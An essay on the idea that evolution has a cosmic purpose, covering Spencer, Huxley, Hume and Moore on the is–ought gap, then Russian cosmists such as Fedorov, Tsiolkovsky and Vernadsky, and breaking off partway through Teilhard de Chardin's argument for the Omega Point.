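# Cosmic purpose in evolution: from Russian cosmism and Teilhard de Chardin to transhumanism and AI succession

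## Evolution, progress and purpose: the ideas needed

Cosmic teleology is the belief that the universe, through evolution, tends toward an end, usually higher mind or consciousness. (Teleology, from the Greek *telos*, "end", is explanation by purpose.) The belief has had religious and secular adherents for more than a century. Russian thinkers of the late nineteenth century held versions of it, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin made it the centre of a theology, and since the 1980s physicists, inventors and AI researchers have given it new forms, in some of which machines succeed humans as the leading kind of mind. They disagree about what the end is and who or what will reach it, but most of them at some point move from describing what evolution does to saying what people should do. Whether that step is justified depends on what exactly they mean when they say that evolution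 is going somewhere.

### Direction, value and duty

A *direction claim* holds that evolution has a lasting trend, for example toward complexity or intelligence. A *value claim* holds that what the trend leads to is better than what it replaces. A *duty claim* holds that we ought to help the trend along, or at least not resist it. People often make all three at once, and the word "progress" makes this easy because it can mean moving forward, getting better, or both.

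The claims are independent, as three examples of fish in a village's lake show. Suppose the village's nets let small fish slip through. Large fish are caught before they breed, small ones survive, and the fish shrink over the generations for as long as the village keeps those nets. The direction claim is true, but smaller fish are no better for anyone and nobody has a duty to shrink them. Suppose instead that a few mild winters let a healthier strain spread until the cold returns. The change is an improvement, but it is not a lasting trend, and the villagers have no duty to prolong it if that would mean heating the lake at ruinous cost. Or suppose the fish vary from decade to decade with no trend and no gain, and the villagers have promised the lake's owner not to interfere. Their promise then gives them a duty to leave the change alone.

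Each of the three claims therefore needs its own argument. The direction claim needs evidence from the history of life, where biologists have measured some trends and dispute others. The value claim needs a standard of better and worse, and the duty claim needs a moral principle that connects the better outcome to what people must do.

### Natural selection and its rivals

Natural selection, which Charles Darwin proposed in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. The lake meets all its conditions because the fish differ in size, offspring resemble their parents, and small fish leave more offspring than large ones. None of these conditions depends on the future. If the village changes to traps that hold only small fish, the same process will make the fish larger again. A variant does not spread faster today because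 it would save the species in a thousand years, and it can spread even if it will later ruin the species. Complex organs can arise this way, but only through steps that did no serious harm when they occurred. Darwin did not always interpret selection so strictly. Near the end of the *Origin*, he wrote that bodily and mental endowments "will tend to progress towards perfection".

Some biologists of the next generation doubted that selection could explain long, steady trends, especially in features that seemed useless. They proposed orthogenesis instead, the idea that an inner drive pushes lineages in a fixed direction. The German zoologist Theodor Eimer made the word popular in 1898. He argued that living things vary in only a few definite directions, "without the least regard for utility", according to extracts from his book in *Orthogenesis and "Runaway Evolution"*, a course text from the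 Université catholique de Louvain. Selection could then remove what was harmful and strengthen what was already useful, but it could not create anything. Eimer attributed the drive to the material composition of the body, not to a purpose, and in a passage quoted in *The telomeric sync model of speciation* he denied any link with the "principle of perfection" of the botanist Carl Nägeli. His theory claimed that evolution has a direction, without claiming that the direction is good.

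The standard example of orthogenesis was the Irish elk, an extinct giant deer whose antlers could span three and a half metres and weigh 40 kilograms. According to the theory, the lineage could vary only toward bigger antlers, and its antlers kept getting bigger until it died out. Darwinians replied that large antlers came with large bodies, but nobody had measured the relation until the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould examined 79 skulls and antlers in a study published in 1974. He found that the antlers grew out of proportion to the body. He also argued that they were useful in themselves, for display and ritual combat, and attributed the extinction to a change of climate. Biologists had abandoned orthogenesis long before then. According to the Louvain text, it fell because early genetics found little evidence that variation is limited to particular directions; it lasted longest among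 palaeontologists, who were less able to study how variation arises.

The French philosopher Henri Bergson, in *Creative Evolution* (1907), rejected both blind mechanism and the idea that life carries out a plan, because both imply that the future is already contained in the present. He proposed instead a single vital impetus (*élan vital*), psychological in nature, which divides into diverging lines as it meets the resistance of matter. He attributed any harmony among living things to this common origin, not to a common goal. Looking back, we can describe evolution as if life had pursued an end, but its direction comes into being only as life evolves, so the description can never serve as a forecast. Bergson nevertheless gave humanity a privileged place. He believed that consciousness had freed itself from automatism in man alone, and in this "quite special sense" he called man the end of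 evolution, while denying that there had been "any project or plan". His third chapter ends by comparing all of humanity to a charging army able to overcome every obstacle, "perhaps even death", an image that readers could easily remember while forgetting that he had ruled out forecasts.

Bergson's evidence was that similar complex organs, such as eyes, appear in lineages that separated long ago. Two people wandering at random may happen to meet, he wrote, but they will not trace identical curves along the way, and he thought it just as unlikely that accidental variations would produce the same organ twice. The comparison leaves out selection. Variations may arise by accident, but selection keeps the useful ones, so separate lineages can evolve similar organs without a shared impulse.

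### Spencer and Huxley

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer identified evolution with progress before Darwin published his theory. In *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857) he described a single law by which the heavens, organisms and societies all develop from the uniform and simple to the varied and complex, or, in his terms, from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous. Bergson later objected that this formula uses one or two concepts from the human intellect, itself a product of evolution, to represent the whole of evolution. Spencer also based political conclusions on the law. According to Fordham University's *Internet Modern History Sourcebook*, he believed that society was evolving toward more freedom for individuals and that governments should therefore intervene little.

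His ethics followed the same course. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer defined the subject of ethics as the form conduct takes in the last stages of its evolution, when "the highest type of being" must live among ever more of its fellows. He wrote that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes less militant and more industrial, and as cooperation and mutual aid replace mutual injury. This is not the praise of ruthlessness that people often associate with his name. It was contentious because Spencer seemed to recommend peaceful cooperation on the ground that evolution was heading there.

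In May 1893 the biologist T. H. Huxley, who had been Darwin's most prominent public defender, surprised an Oxford audience by attacking that warrant in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. To the philosopher Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), the conclusion seemed "something like a palinode", or recantation, from a man the public regarded as the prophet of evolution.

Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but so had immoral ones: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Evolution could explain how both arose without giving any new reason to prefer one to the other, just as explaining how the sense of beauty evolved would not make anything more or less beautiful. He found a second mistake in Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If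 the northern hemisphere cooled again, Huxley pointed out, the fittest might be lichens, diatoms (single-celled algae) and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

Huxley not only denied that the struggle for existence was a guide to conduct, but concluded that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process, his name for the ceaseless change and strife of nature, rather than imitating it or running away from it. In his view, the cunning and ferocity that had served early humans well had become defects in civil society, which punishes their worst outbreaks "by axe and rope". The struggle rewards self-assertion, but virtue demands self-restraint and aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He promised no final victory, because instincts bred into people over millions of years would not yield in a few centuries, and the Earth's upward course would some day turn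 downward. Yet he saw no limit to how far organised intelligence might improve the conditions of life for a period longer than recorded history.

Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), replied within months that if Huxley set man, the microcosm, against the macrocosm, man might well "get the worst of it". A harder question for Huxley is where the moral capacity comes from if the cosmic process did not produce it. Huxley himself half conceded that it did. He remarked that wolves could not hunt in packs without an unspoken understanding not to attack one another, and he described the energy at work in human intelligence as akin to the energy that pervades the universe. If so, morality is one product of evolution at odds with others, and the talk of combat is a figure of speech for choosing among evolved tendencies. His grandson Julian Huxley later built his own answer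 on this continuity between evolution and morality. But the elder Huxley's main argument survives the concession, because anyone who chooses among evolved tendencies needs a standard, and the fact that all of them evolved does not supply one.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume had made the logical point behind Huxley's lecture a century and a half earlier, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason alone does not discover right and wrong by comparing things and finding relations between them. He asked his readers to imagine an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling, becomes taller than the parent tree and kills it. Every relation that holds in the murder of a parent holds here too, since one party caused the other's existence and the other then destroyed it, yet nobody finds the sapling guilty. To the objection that a sapling has no will, Hume answered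 that a will is only a different cause of the same relations. The example fits evolution closely, because descendants displace their ancestors all the time, and that displacement is not in itself a crime or an achievement.

A little later, in the chapter's most famous passage, Hume observes that writers on morals begin with statements about what *is* and *is not*, then change without warning to what *ought* and *ought not* to be. He says that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers owe the reader a reason for it. On the usual reading, Hume means that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Even if more intelligent species had always displaced less intelligent ones, it would not follow that a less intelligent species ought to make way.

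The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), brought a related charge against Spencer by name. Moore held that goodness is simple and cannot be analysed in non-moral terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he called the denial of this the "naturalistic fallacy" and found it in both hedonists and evolutionary moralists. Someone who takes "better" simply to mean "more evolved" commits this fallacy. On Moore's account, Spencer had shown at length that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved, then claimed to have shown that they have ethical sanction, with no sign that he knew he had left out a step.

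Moore was cautious about what he attributed to Spencer, whose language he called "extremely loose". He admitted that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau was a clearer example, and that Spencer elsewhere supplied the missing premise that life is good if it brings a surplus of agreeable feeling. That premise makes Spencer a hedonist, for whom the more evolved is better only where it is more pleasant. Moore thought Spencer had not followed this through. Spencer treated conduct as better if it produces more life and if life is pleasant on balance, but these conditions are not enough if only pleasure counts. Two lives with sixty units of pleasure each contain more pleasure than a hundred lives with one unit each. Preferring the hundred lives means valuing quantity of life for its own sake, which brings back the assumption that the appeal to pleasure was meant to replace.

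Moore also doubted that evolution has a direction. Natural selection, he wrote, is a law in the sense that the same conditions always produce the same results. Evolution as an ascent from lower to higher is only "a temporary historical process", which took place because conditions on Earth happened to suit it. Under other conditions, the same law would produce decline or the extinction of man. He also criticised the habit of treating survival as a sign of merit. When people cited the North American Indians to show that "higher races" tended to outlive lower ones, Moore remarked dryly that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us".

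The usual reply to Hume and Moore is that facts about evolution can bear on ethics when combined with a moral premise, and both men's arguments allow for this. Moore himself saw no fallacy in holding that the more evolved has in fact turned out better, or that being more evolved is a reliable sign of being better, provided that ethical argument first settles what "better" is. He also saw none in using the theory to learn what it is possible to attain and by what means. Moore called this last role "humble" and "ancillary", but it is the one that Huxley gave to evolution. Huxley began from the premise that people have a duty to better things where they can. He combined this duty with the evolutionary claim that aggressive instincts are old and strong, and concluded that laws and education should restrain them. The moral force of such an argument comes entirely from its moral premise, so a critic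 has to examine that premise.

Moore rejected the view that a trend in evolution is by itself a reason for people to follow it. He called this view fallacious "apart from metaphysical presuppositions", which he discussed separately. Someone who believes that a good God directs evolution does have a reason to treat its direction as evidence of what is good, but has to defend the belief about God as well as the claim about the trend.

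## Russian cosmism: Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky

According to an article in The Conversation, a group of Soviet intellectuals adopted the label "Russian cosmism" in the 1970s for some earlier Russian thinkers whose esoteric writings excited them. The three men usually considered central to cosmism had all been dead for at least 25 years by then. Nikolai Fedorov was a librarian and Orthodox Christian who wanted science to raise the dead. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of rocketry, believed that every atom can feel. Vladimir Vernadsky was a geochemist who studied what living things do to the Earth's crust.

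Gacheva (2019), in *Russian Cosmism in the ideas and the people*, presents Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky as members of one movement, with "active evolution" as one of its basic ideas. Others have discussed them without calling them cosmists. *An early fan of Mother Earth from Mother Russia*, a review in Times Higher Education, expresses surprise that the foreword and introduction to the English edition of Vernadsky's main book do not describe him as one. All three thought that mind would change nature on a planetary or cosmic scale, but they disagreed about whether nature was already heading that way and about what the living owe to those whose place they take.

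### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov (1829–1903) was the illegitimate son of a prince and worked in the library of the Rumyantsev Museum in Moscow. Young (2013), in *Russian thought lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the utopia of the resurrected*, says that he lived on tea and hard rolls, gave away any furniture that accumulated in his rooms, and published nothing, perhaps because he opposed copyright. After his death, two followers compiled his papers as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, and two volumes came out, in 1906 and 1913.

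Fedorov's common task is to abolish death and physically bring back to life everyone who has ever lived. Dostoevsky wrote to one of Fedorov's followers in 1878 to ask whether Fedorov meant this literally, with real bodies. He did, and he meant that humans should do it. Dobieszewski points out that Fedorov relied on a small difference between two Russian words, *voskresenie*, resurrection, and *voskreshenie*, the raising of the dead by someone. Humans cannot repeat Christ's resurrection, which is a matter between God the Father and the Son, but they have to follow the example of the raising of Lazarus. Fedorov wrote that Christ had shown them what to do "but not how", and finding out how was the work of science.

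Fedorov traced every other human trouble to death. He thought poverty, which socialists wanted to end, would last as long as death did. He saw death as the effect of nature, a blind force that breaks wholes into pieces. He wrote during the great droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, and Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, argue that his whole project grew out of them. He wanted people to study nature as a "death-bearing force" and find technical means of stopping it. He thought people die because they have so far been passive. His remedy was regulation, which meant bringing natural processes under rational control, from the weather to the motion of the heavenly bodies.

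Fedorov wanted every branch of learning to help resurrect the dead. Historians and museums would gather knowledge of the ancestors, biologists would work out how bodies are made, and physicists would make space travel possible. Space travel was necessary because Fedorov believed that some of the particles that once made up the dead were no longer on Earth. Research teams would collect them from the Moon, the planets and beyond. The resurrected would then settle other worlds, some in bodies rebuilt for conditions that no human can now survive. After that, no one would be born or die.

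Fedorov's programme is a proposal for what humans should do, not a forecast. *Nikolay Fyodorov's Attempt to Link Aristotelian and Kantian Natural Teleology* (Martynova, 2024) compares his thought with the older tradition of finding purposes in nature. Aristotle thought that the parts of a living body are organised in the best way for doing what they do. Kant held that we have to judge an organism as if an idea had guided its formation, with each part serving the others and served by them, though we can never know that nature really has purposes. Kant's main examples were growth, reproduction and healing, whereas Fedorov looked at disease and death. Fedorov reasoned that if a body exists for its own sake and is organised to keep itself going, then a body that sickens and dies is badly organised, and so is the nature that produced it. He kept the concept of purpose but denied that nature satisfies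 it, so humans would have to supply the purpose by conceiving what nature should be and building the technology to make it so.

Fedorov nonetheless saw a direction in evolution, a tendency toward the birth of consciousness and reason, according to the encyclopedia article *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich*. He wrote that nature becomes conscious of itself in man and strives to control itself. The nervous system already regulates the body to some extent, and he took it as a model for regulating everything else. But Martynova argues that in his view natural processes could never finish the work without human direction. He credited evolution only with giving humans reason, the instrument they would use. T. H. Huxley also refused to take moral instruction from nature, but he expected only to hold the struggle for existence in check, whereas Fedorov meant to abolish it along with death.

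Fedorov's attack on progress follows from the same view of nature. In nature the young displace the old, and he thought that believers in progress had copied this into human history and called it improvement. In his view, they treat each generation as the judge of the one before. Chepurin and Dubilet quote his phrase for this attitude, "generational egoism", and his verdict, "Progress is true hell". He thought the properly human task was to lead the victims of progress out of that hell. Hume had used the sapling that kills its parent tree to show that displacement in nature is no crime. For Fedorov the sapling shows what is wrong with nature, and human beings, who can know better, become guilty when they live by its rule. On his view, therefore, no generation may serve merely as a step toward a later one, and even immortality would be a failure if it excluded everyone who had already died.

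Fedorov's moral premise is that children owe a debt to their parents, which he extends to the whole human past. In the translated extract *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection*, he asks each person to recognise himself as "a son of all the deceased fathers". This rests on the belief that God entrusted the world to human care. Fedorov infers from that belief that God has given people a task, never that evolution must be heading somewhere good.

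It is unclear whether the dead could be resurrected at all. The historian Andrzej Walicki, whom Young quotes, found in Fedorov "an almost magical belief" in human power over nature. Collecting the particles of the dead would not be enough, since a person depends on how the particles are arranged, and the same atom may have belonged to many people. Fedorov would probably have answered that nobody knows what science can do until the learned work together, which is true but gives no reason to expect success. People might still have a duty to attempt the resurrection, but not a duty to accomplish it if it were proved impossible.

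The objection that Fedorov's project would harm the living is harder to dismiss. The political theorist Sergei Prozorov sees Fedorov as a radical remaker of human life and, in part, a precursor of Stalinism. Chepurin and Dubilet disagree, arguing that Fedorov refused to put the living first and so could not have sacrificed one group for the flourishing of another. They are right about his principle, but people who did not choose the project would still have to give it all their labour and stop having children. It would also be bad for other animals. Martynova notes that Fedorov blamed nature's blindness for the existence of swimming, flying and predatory creatures that destroy one another, and wanted to bring them under the rule of human reason. She reads Kant as limiting the use of nature as a tool. A comparable limit is difficult to find in Fedorov.

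### Tsiolkovsky and the removal of imperfect life

Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) spent three years studying at the museum where Fedorov worked, and Young counts him as Fedorov's disciple. Both men wanted humanity to settle space and overcome death. But Tsiolkovsky had a different argument for immortality, which implies that there is nobody to resurrect. He wrote about 150 manuscripts on what he called cosmic philosophy, and three short texts from his last years contain the whole argument.

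*Theorems of Life (As an Addendum and Clarification on Monism)*, which Tsiolkovsky typed between 1928 and 1930, arranges nature in a chain from humans through fish and bacteria to minerals and elements. He argues that the links differ only in degree, so feeling cannot stop at any point in the chain, and even an atom must have a trace of it. In his view, the atom has no memory or reason. It is like a gramophone record that lies still in a stone and is played in a brain, where it passively feels what the animal feels. Because suns and planets are always breaking up and re-forming, every atom will enter living bodies repeatedly. Billions of years may pass between these lives, but the atom does not feel them, so it experiences its lives as one continuous life.

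For Tsiolkovsky, how good that life is depends on the creatures the universe contains. *The Cosmic Philosophy*, written in May 1935 and first printed by a Soviet magazine in 1981, estimates that at least a million billion billion planets have life and intelligence. Their ages differ enormously. The Earth is young, and in the billions of years it has left, people will improve in body, mind and morals until nothing as imperfect as present-day plants, animals and humans remains. Tsiolkovsky believed this had already happened on older planets. Their inhabitants travel between worlds as easily as we take a train, and can multiply as fast as they like. They also remember the pain of their own evolution and want to spare others from it.

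So they visit planets where life is still primitive, destroy it "as much as possible without suffering", and settle their own perfect kind in its place. *The Will of the Universe* (1928) compares them to a gardener who weeds a plot and plants useful vegetables. Tsiolkovsky reasons that they have had ample time to do this nearly everywhere, so suffering in the universe is as hard to notice as a speck of dust on a field of snow. He therefore considers the cosmos as a whole good and calls its "will" faultless. By this he means that the universe produced every mind and everything minds do, and that one can judge it by the total result.

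The Earth is an obvious counterexample to this conclusion. Tsiolkovsky answered that even a perfect universe suffers some decline and needs fresh stock. He thought advanced beings therefore leave a few late planets, including Earth, to develop in their own painful way, because these may produce better results than the old ones did. In 1928 he gave further reasons why nobody had noticed extraterrestrial visitors: people might take them for gods and turn fanatical, and scientists had dismissed possible signs of them out of prejudice. He added that he had twice witnessed such signs himself.

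Tsiolkovsky's inference about the universe is weaker than it looks. With so many planets, even a rare kind of civilisation should arise somewhere, but that includes powerful civilisations that are cruel or never leave home. He excludes these by assuming that a mature mind is reasonable and that reasonable beings do no evil to themselves. He extends this to kindness towards others by arguing that any atom may later become part of a suffering creature, so advanced beings protect their own future by abolishing suffering. The theory is also nearly impossible to test, because Earth, the only inhabited planet anyone has examined, does not fit it, and he classes Earth as a rare exception.

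The exception also weakens the case for weeding. If a planet left to struggle may produce something that the perfect beings lack, then every planet they have cleared might have done so too. They would have to know in advance which primitive creatures would have promising descendants, and Tsiolkovsky does not explain how they could.

He recognised the moral question. "Is this good, is it not cruel?" he asks of the destruction. He answers that without it animals would go on tearing one another apart for millions of years, whereas the intervention would end their pain in years or even days and replace them with happy beings, which he calls millions of times better. Because he judges the outcomes by the total of happiness over suffering, Moore's objection that Spencer took "more evolved" to mean "better" does not apply to him. His reply also has some force, since wild animals suffer a great deal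 and a person who cares about them cannot simply assume that leaving them alone is kind.

But the comparison covers only totals. The creatures who suffer die, and different ones enjoy the happiness. The advanced beings could instead relieve pain by healing animals or improving their lives, but Tsiolkovsky passes over these options. The goal in *The Will of the Universe* is to remove all imperfect life, and he counts present-day humans as imperfect too. Only our possible usefulness as breeding stock for the cosmos protects us. If the advanced beings changed their minds about our prospects, his argument would give us no claim to stay.

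Tsiolkovsky's deeper defence is that nobody really dies, because the atoms of a destroyed animal will live again, almost certainly in bliss. His own theorems undermine this comfort. He argues in them that a body replaces its atoms many times over, and that the new atoms "remember" a past they never had because of the structure of the brain. He concludes that we need not fear death, since other atoms will undergo it. But by the same reasoning, other atoms will enjoy the future happiness. If memory and hope belong to the structure, killing the animal destroys what had them. If only atoms matter, it is unclear why two lives of the same atom, with no memory between them, should count as one continuous life.

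In the 1935 essay, Tsiolkovsky also worried that those who start wars receive the same reward as Galileo, since every atom enters the same happy universe. He called this "unpleasant" but kept the conclusion. He wrote in the same essay that kinship has no meaning beyond the grave. Fedorov, who had built his entire ethics on kinship with the dead, would have recognised in Tsiolkovsky's happy cosmos the progress he condemned, with its losers now on most planets.

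### Vernadsky and the noosphere

Vernadsky (1863–1945) worked on a smaller scale, a single planet, and with much better evidence. He studied living matter, meaning all the organisms on Earth at a given time, and treated it as a geological force. Plants turn sunlight into chemical energy, other organisms live on that energy, and together they move elements through soil, water and air and help to form minerals. He took the word "biosphere" from the Austrian geologist Eduard Suess, who had used it for the zone of the Earth that life occupies. Rispoli and Grinevald's *Vladimir Vernadsky and the Co-evolution of the Biosphere* explains that Vernadsky widened it to mean a system powered by the Sun in which life alters its own surroundings. For example, living things produce free oxygen, some of which becomes ozone, and the ozone absorbs radiation that would otherwise kill life at the surface. Life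 has thus enlarged the region where it can exist. Vernadsky set out the theory in *The Biosphere* (1926).

Vernadsky used "noosphere", from the Greek *noos*, "mind", to mean a new state of the biosphere in which human thought, working through science and engineering, becomes the main cause of change on the planet. It is as material as the biosphere. He pointed to mines and canals, the use of steam, electricity and radioactivity, boreholes kilometres deep, and aeroplanes more than 20 kilometres up. A geologist could in principle detect all of this in the Earth's chemistry.

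Vernadsky also thought that evolution had been leading up to it. In a passage in P2P Foundation's *Evolution of Living Matter Is Proceeding in a Definite Direction*, he credits two American geologists, James Dwight Dana and Joseph Le Conte, with having found before 1859 that living matter evolves in a definite direction. Dana called the trend "cephalization". Animals first had rudimentary nervous systems in the Cambrian period, and from then on nervous systems improved and brains grew, ending in human beings capable of science. Vernadsky called this an empirical generalisation, meaning a summary of what the record contains, so it does not require the inner drive that believers in orthogenesis had looked for.

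Vernadsky's generalisation fits poorly with his own concept of living matter as the sum of all organisms. Most living matter consists of plants and microbes, which have no nervous system and show no sign of acquiring one. Dana described a change in some lines of animals. That change may well explain how a species able to transform the planet arose, but it does not establish that the living world as a whole was moving toward such a species.

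Vernadsky also left unclear whether the noosphere depends on what people choose to do. Victoria Myznikova, writing for the Environment & Society Portal in 2023, presents two of his statements together. In one, humanity gains the power to rebuild the biosphere in its own interest, while in the other the noosphere is no accident and does not depend on human will. The geographers Jonathan Oldfield and Denis Shaw, whom she cites, see a tension between his trust in human management and the evolutionary forces he thought drove the noosphere. There is little point in urging people toward a noosphere that will come whatever they decide, but if it depends on their decisions, the history of the brain cannot guarantee it. Vernadsky died before developing the idea further.

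Vernadsky had no doubt that the noosphere was a good thing. In 1943 he gave 100,000 roubles of award money to Soviet defence and wrote to Stalin about the noosphere, enclosing an article. A diary entry in *The Noospheric Concept of Evolution, Globalization and Big History* records his hope that the article would be widely published. It came out the next year in a biology journal with a small print run. In January 1945, *American Scientist* published an English translation by his son George, titled *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* (Vernadsky, 1945). According to Rispoli and Grinevald, Vernadsky foresaw the danger of atomic war, yet his last writings associate the noosphere with a new morality and a new humanism.

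Nothing in the geology supports that association, and later scientists have reached a gloomier conclusion from much the same facts. In 2000 the chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the name "Anthropocene" for the period in which humans have become a major force on the planet. They listed Vernadsky, Teilhard and the French philosopher Édouard Le Roy among the first to recognise this growing role (Hamilton and Grinevald, 2015). Crutzen had damage in mind, so he and Vernadsky could agree almost entirely on the direction claim, that human activity increasingly governs the Earth's chemistry, while disagreeing about whether the change is good.

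### Where the word came from

Vernadsky, Teilhard and Le Roy were all in Paris in the early 1920s, but accounts of their contact differ. Vernadsky lectured on geochemistry at the Sorbonne in 1922–23 and published the lectures in 1924 as *La Géochimie*. The introductory matter to the English edition of *The Biosphere* states that Teilhard and Le Roy knew of the lectures. The influence of French thought on Vernadsky is well attested. Rispoli and Grinevald trace his view of human industry partly to Bergson's *Homo faber*, man the maker of tools, whom Vernadsky recast as a geological agent.

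The origin of the word "noosphere" is less certain. A contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017) traces it to conversations among Le Roy, Teilhard and Vernadsky in 1924. Some accounts credit Teilhard with using it as early as 1922, and Jasečková and Konvit say that Le Roy introduced it in 1927. These dates need not conflict, because Le Roy and Teilhard were close friends who developed the idea together, and the word may well have circulated in conversation and manuscripts for some years before Le Roy used it in a book. It is probably impossible to establish who said it first, but it seems to have come from the French side. Vernadsky, who was back in the Soviet Union by the time Le Roy's book appeared, adopted the word and gave it his own meaning.

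Vernadsky gave Le Roy and Teilhard a science of the biosphere and took from them the word "noosphere" for what might follow it, but not their doctrine. For Le Roy and Teilhard, the noosphere was a spiritual layer in which minds would come together, and it belonged to a Christian account of where creation was going. Vernadsky meant machines, mines and laboratories as much as minds, and he saw no break between them and the biosphere. Teilhard also kept some distance from Vernadsky's terms. In a note to *The Formation of the Noosphere* (Religion Online), he observes that Vernadsky sometimes uses "biosphere" for the zone that contains life, whereas he himself means the layer of living substance. Later enthusiasts often overlook the disagreement about what the noosphere was made of and treat it as one theory with three authors.

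### Ilyenkov's cosmic sacrifice

The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov proposed that thinking beings renew the universe. *Cosmology of the Spirit*, written in the 1950s and published after his death, at the end of the 1980s, starts from the claim that thought is a necessary attribute of matter. Because matter is infinite in space and time, it is always producing thinking beings somewhere. Ilyenkov held that nothing higher than thought can ever develop, because we could not understand it and admitting it would let God back in. He then considered the heat death of the universe, in which energy spreads out evenly until nothing more can happen. If the universe has always existed and has not yet run down, some process must gather the scattered energy again. Physicists had not found one, and Ilyenkov suggested that thinking beings do this. At the height of their powers, as their region of the cosmos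 cools, they will set off a chain reaction in the smallest structures of matter and turn the dying worlds back into glowing gas. The explosion will destroy them, which he saw as thinking spirit repaying its debt to "Mother Nature", but new stars will form, and in time new minds.

Ilyenkov subtitled the essay a "phantasmagoria", and its physics does not hold up. He needs an eternal universe, since he regards any beginning as a concession to religion, but cosmologists now trace the observable universe back to a hot, dense state some 14 billion years ago. His chain reaction extrapolates from chemical burning to nuclear fission and then to ever deeper levels of matter, without limit. The argument depends mainly on his conviction that the highest form of matter cannot be its most useless, a "barren" flower on a cooling planet. That conviction is a wish about value and does not show what the universe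 is like. Still, the essay differs from most versions of cosmic purpose because it asks humanity to die to start a new cycle, with no superior successor to replace it, and only at a time when its end is coming anyway.

### Cosmism in today's Russia

Since the end of the Soviet Union, cosmism has attracted people looking for a national idea. In 1994 Vladimir Rubanov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, proposed it as a basis for the country's identity. According to The Conversation, the idea was later taken up by the Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank founded in 2012 that has received money from the presidential administration. In November 2020 the club's journal ran an issue meant to show that cosmism and transhumanism are opposites. In the club's account, transhumanists want to free the individual from human nature by joining people to machines, while cosmists want to make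 humanity more spiritual and take the biblical promise of resurrection literally. The club combines advanced technology with religious conservatism and an authoritarian state, and calls the result "technocratic traditionalism". Its president, the writer Aleksandr Prokhanov, coined the phrase "Cosmism-Leninism".

The contrast has some basis in Fedorov, who despised technology that served only the comfort of the living. Young also finds a nationalist streak in him, because Fedorov thought Russia's communal life made it the right place to begin the common task. But he intended the task to resurrect the dead of all nations, while the club ties cosmism to the "historical mission" of one. The rest of the supposed tradition fits the contrast even less well. Vernadsky's noosphere doesn't involve resurrection, and Tsiolkovsky looked forward to a time when nothing like present-day humanity would exist,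 a hope that does little to distinguish him from transhumanists.

Officials have used Vernadsky's ideas in very different ways. Myznikova describes a 1996 presidential decree that equated the arrival of the noosphere with sustainable development and referred to humanity's "spiritual values", which were not part of his concept. A 2022 draft strategy on "nature-like technologies" came closer to his definition and applied it to nuclear reactors, among other things. The Izborsky Club, which claims the same heritage, lists sustainable development among transhumanist errors.

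## Teilhard de Chardin and the Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) worked for many years in China, where he helped study the fossils known as Peking Man. While living in Peking between 1938 and 1940, he wrote the book that gives his fullest account of where evolution is going. His Jesuit superiors did not allow him to publish his ideas on evolution and faith. According to *The Human Phenomenon* (1961), an article in *Theological Studies*, friends copied and circulated his manuscripts, so he gained enthusiastic readers but no reviewers who might have corrected him. He left his papers to friends, and the book appeared in France in 1955, the year he died. An English translation followed in 1959, with an admiring introduction by the biologist Julian Huxley.

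Teilhard de Chardin (1955), in *The Phenomenon of Man*, asks readers to take the work "purely and simply as a scientific treatise". He promises to describe how things appear to an observer and to leave metaphysics and theology to others, although his argument starts with atoms and ends with God.

### From atoms to Omega

The argument has seven steps.

1. *All matter has an inner side.* We know from our own case that consciousness exists. Teilhard thought that nothing in evolution is wholly new, so whatever appears must have existed earlier in a fainter form. He concludes that every particle has a "within" as well as the "without" that physicists study, although in an atom the within is too faint to detect. Tsiolkovsky had used much the same reasoning to give atoms feeling.

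2. *Energy has two components.* We must eat to think, but one slice of bread can feed very different thoughts, so Teilhard doubts that the body simply converts physical energy into mental energy. He assumes instead that all energy is psychic at bottom and has two parts in each particle. Tangential energy, the kind physicists measure, links the particle to others as complex as itself. Radial energy draws it toward greater complexity. When particles combine into a more complex arrangement their radial energy grows, and this helps to bring about further arrangements.

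3. *Consciousness rises with complexity.* Wherever we find a more developed consciousness, Teilhard says, we also find a richer and better organised body. He makes this a law for the whole universe, the law of complexity-consciousness. Under it, matter passes from a very large number of simple units to a smaller number of complex and more conscious ones.

4. *The nervous system shows the direction of evolution.* A biologist who classifies animals by their teeth or wings finds endless variety. Teilhard classifies them by their brains and finds an order. Mammals have larger and more folded brains than other vertebrates, placental mammals are ahead of marsupials, and later members of a lineage are usually ahead of earlier ones. In insects, too, the nerve centres become concentrated in the head. Primates kept unspecialised limbs and teeth while their brains grew, which is why he puts them, and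 humans above all, at the front of the whole movement.

5. *Reflection is a threshold.* An animal knows things, but a human being also knows that he knows. Teilhard compares the change to water that reaches boiling point and turns to vapour when it receives a little more heat. Our ancestors' bodies hardly altered, but they could now reason, plan and foresee the future. He allows no halfway stage, so the first reflective being must have had parents who were not reflective.

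6. *Human thought folds in on itself because the Earth is round.* On an endless plain people could have gone on spreading out. On a sphere they run out of room and have to deal with one another. Teilhard sees this pressure building from the Neolithic period onward, and railways, aircraft and radio have since extended each person's influence over the whole planet. He expects the noosphere, this layer of human thought, to draw together until mankind as a whole reflects on itself, as individuals once began to do.

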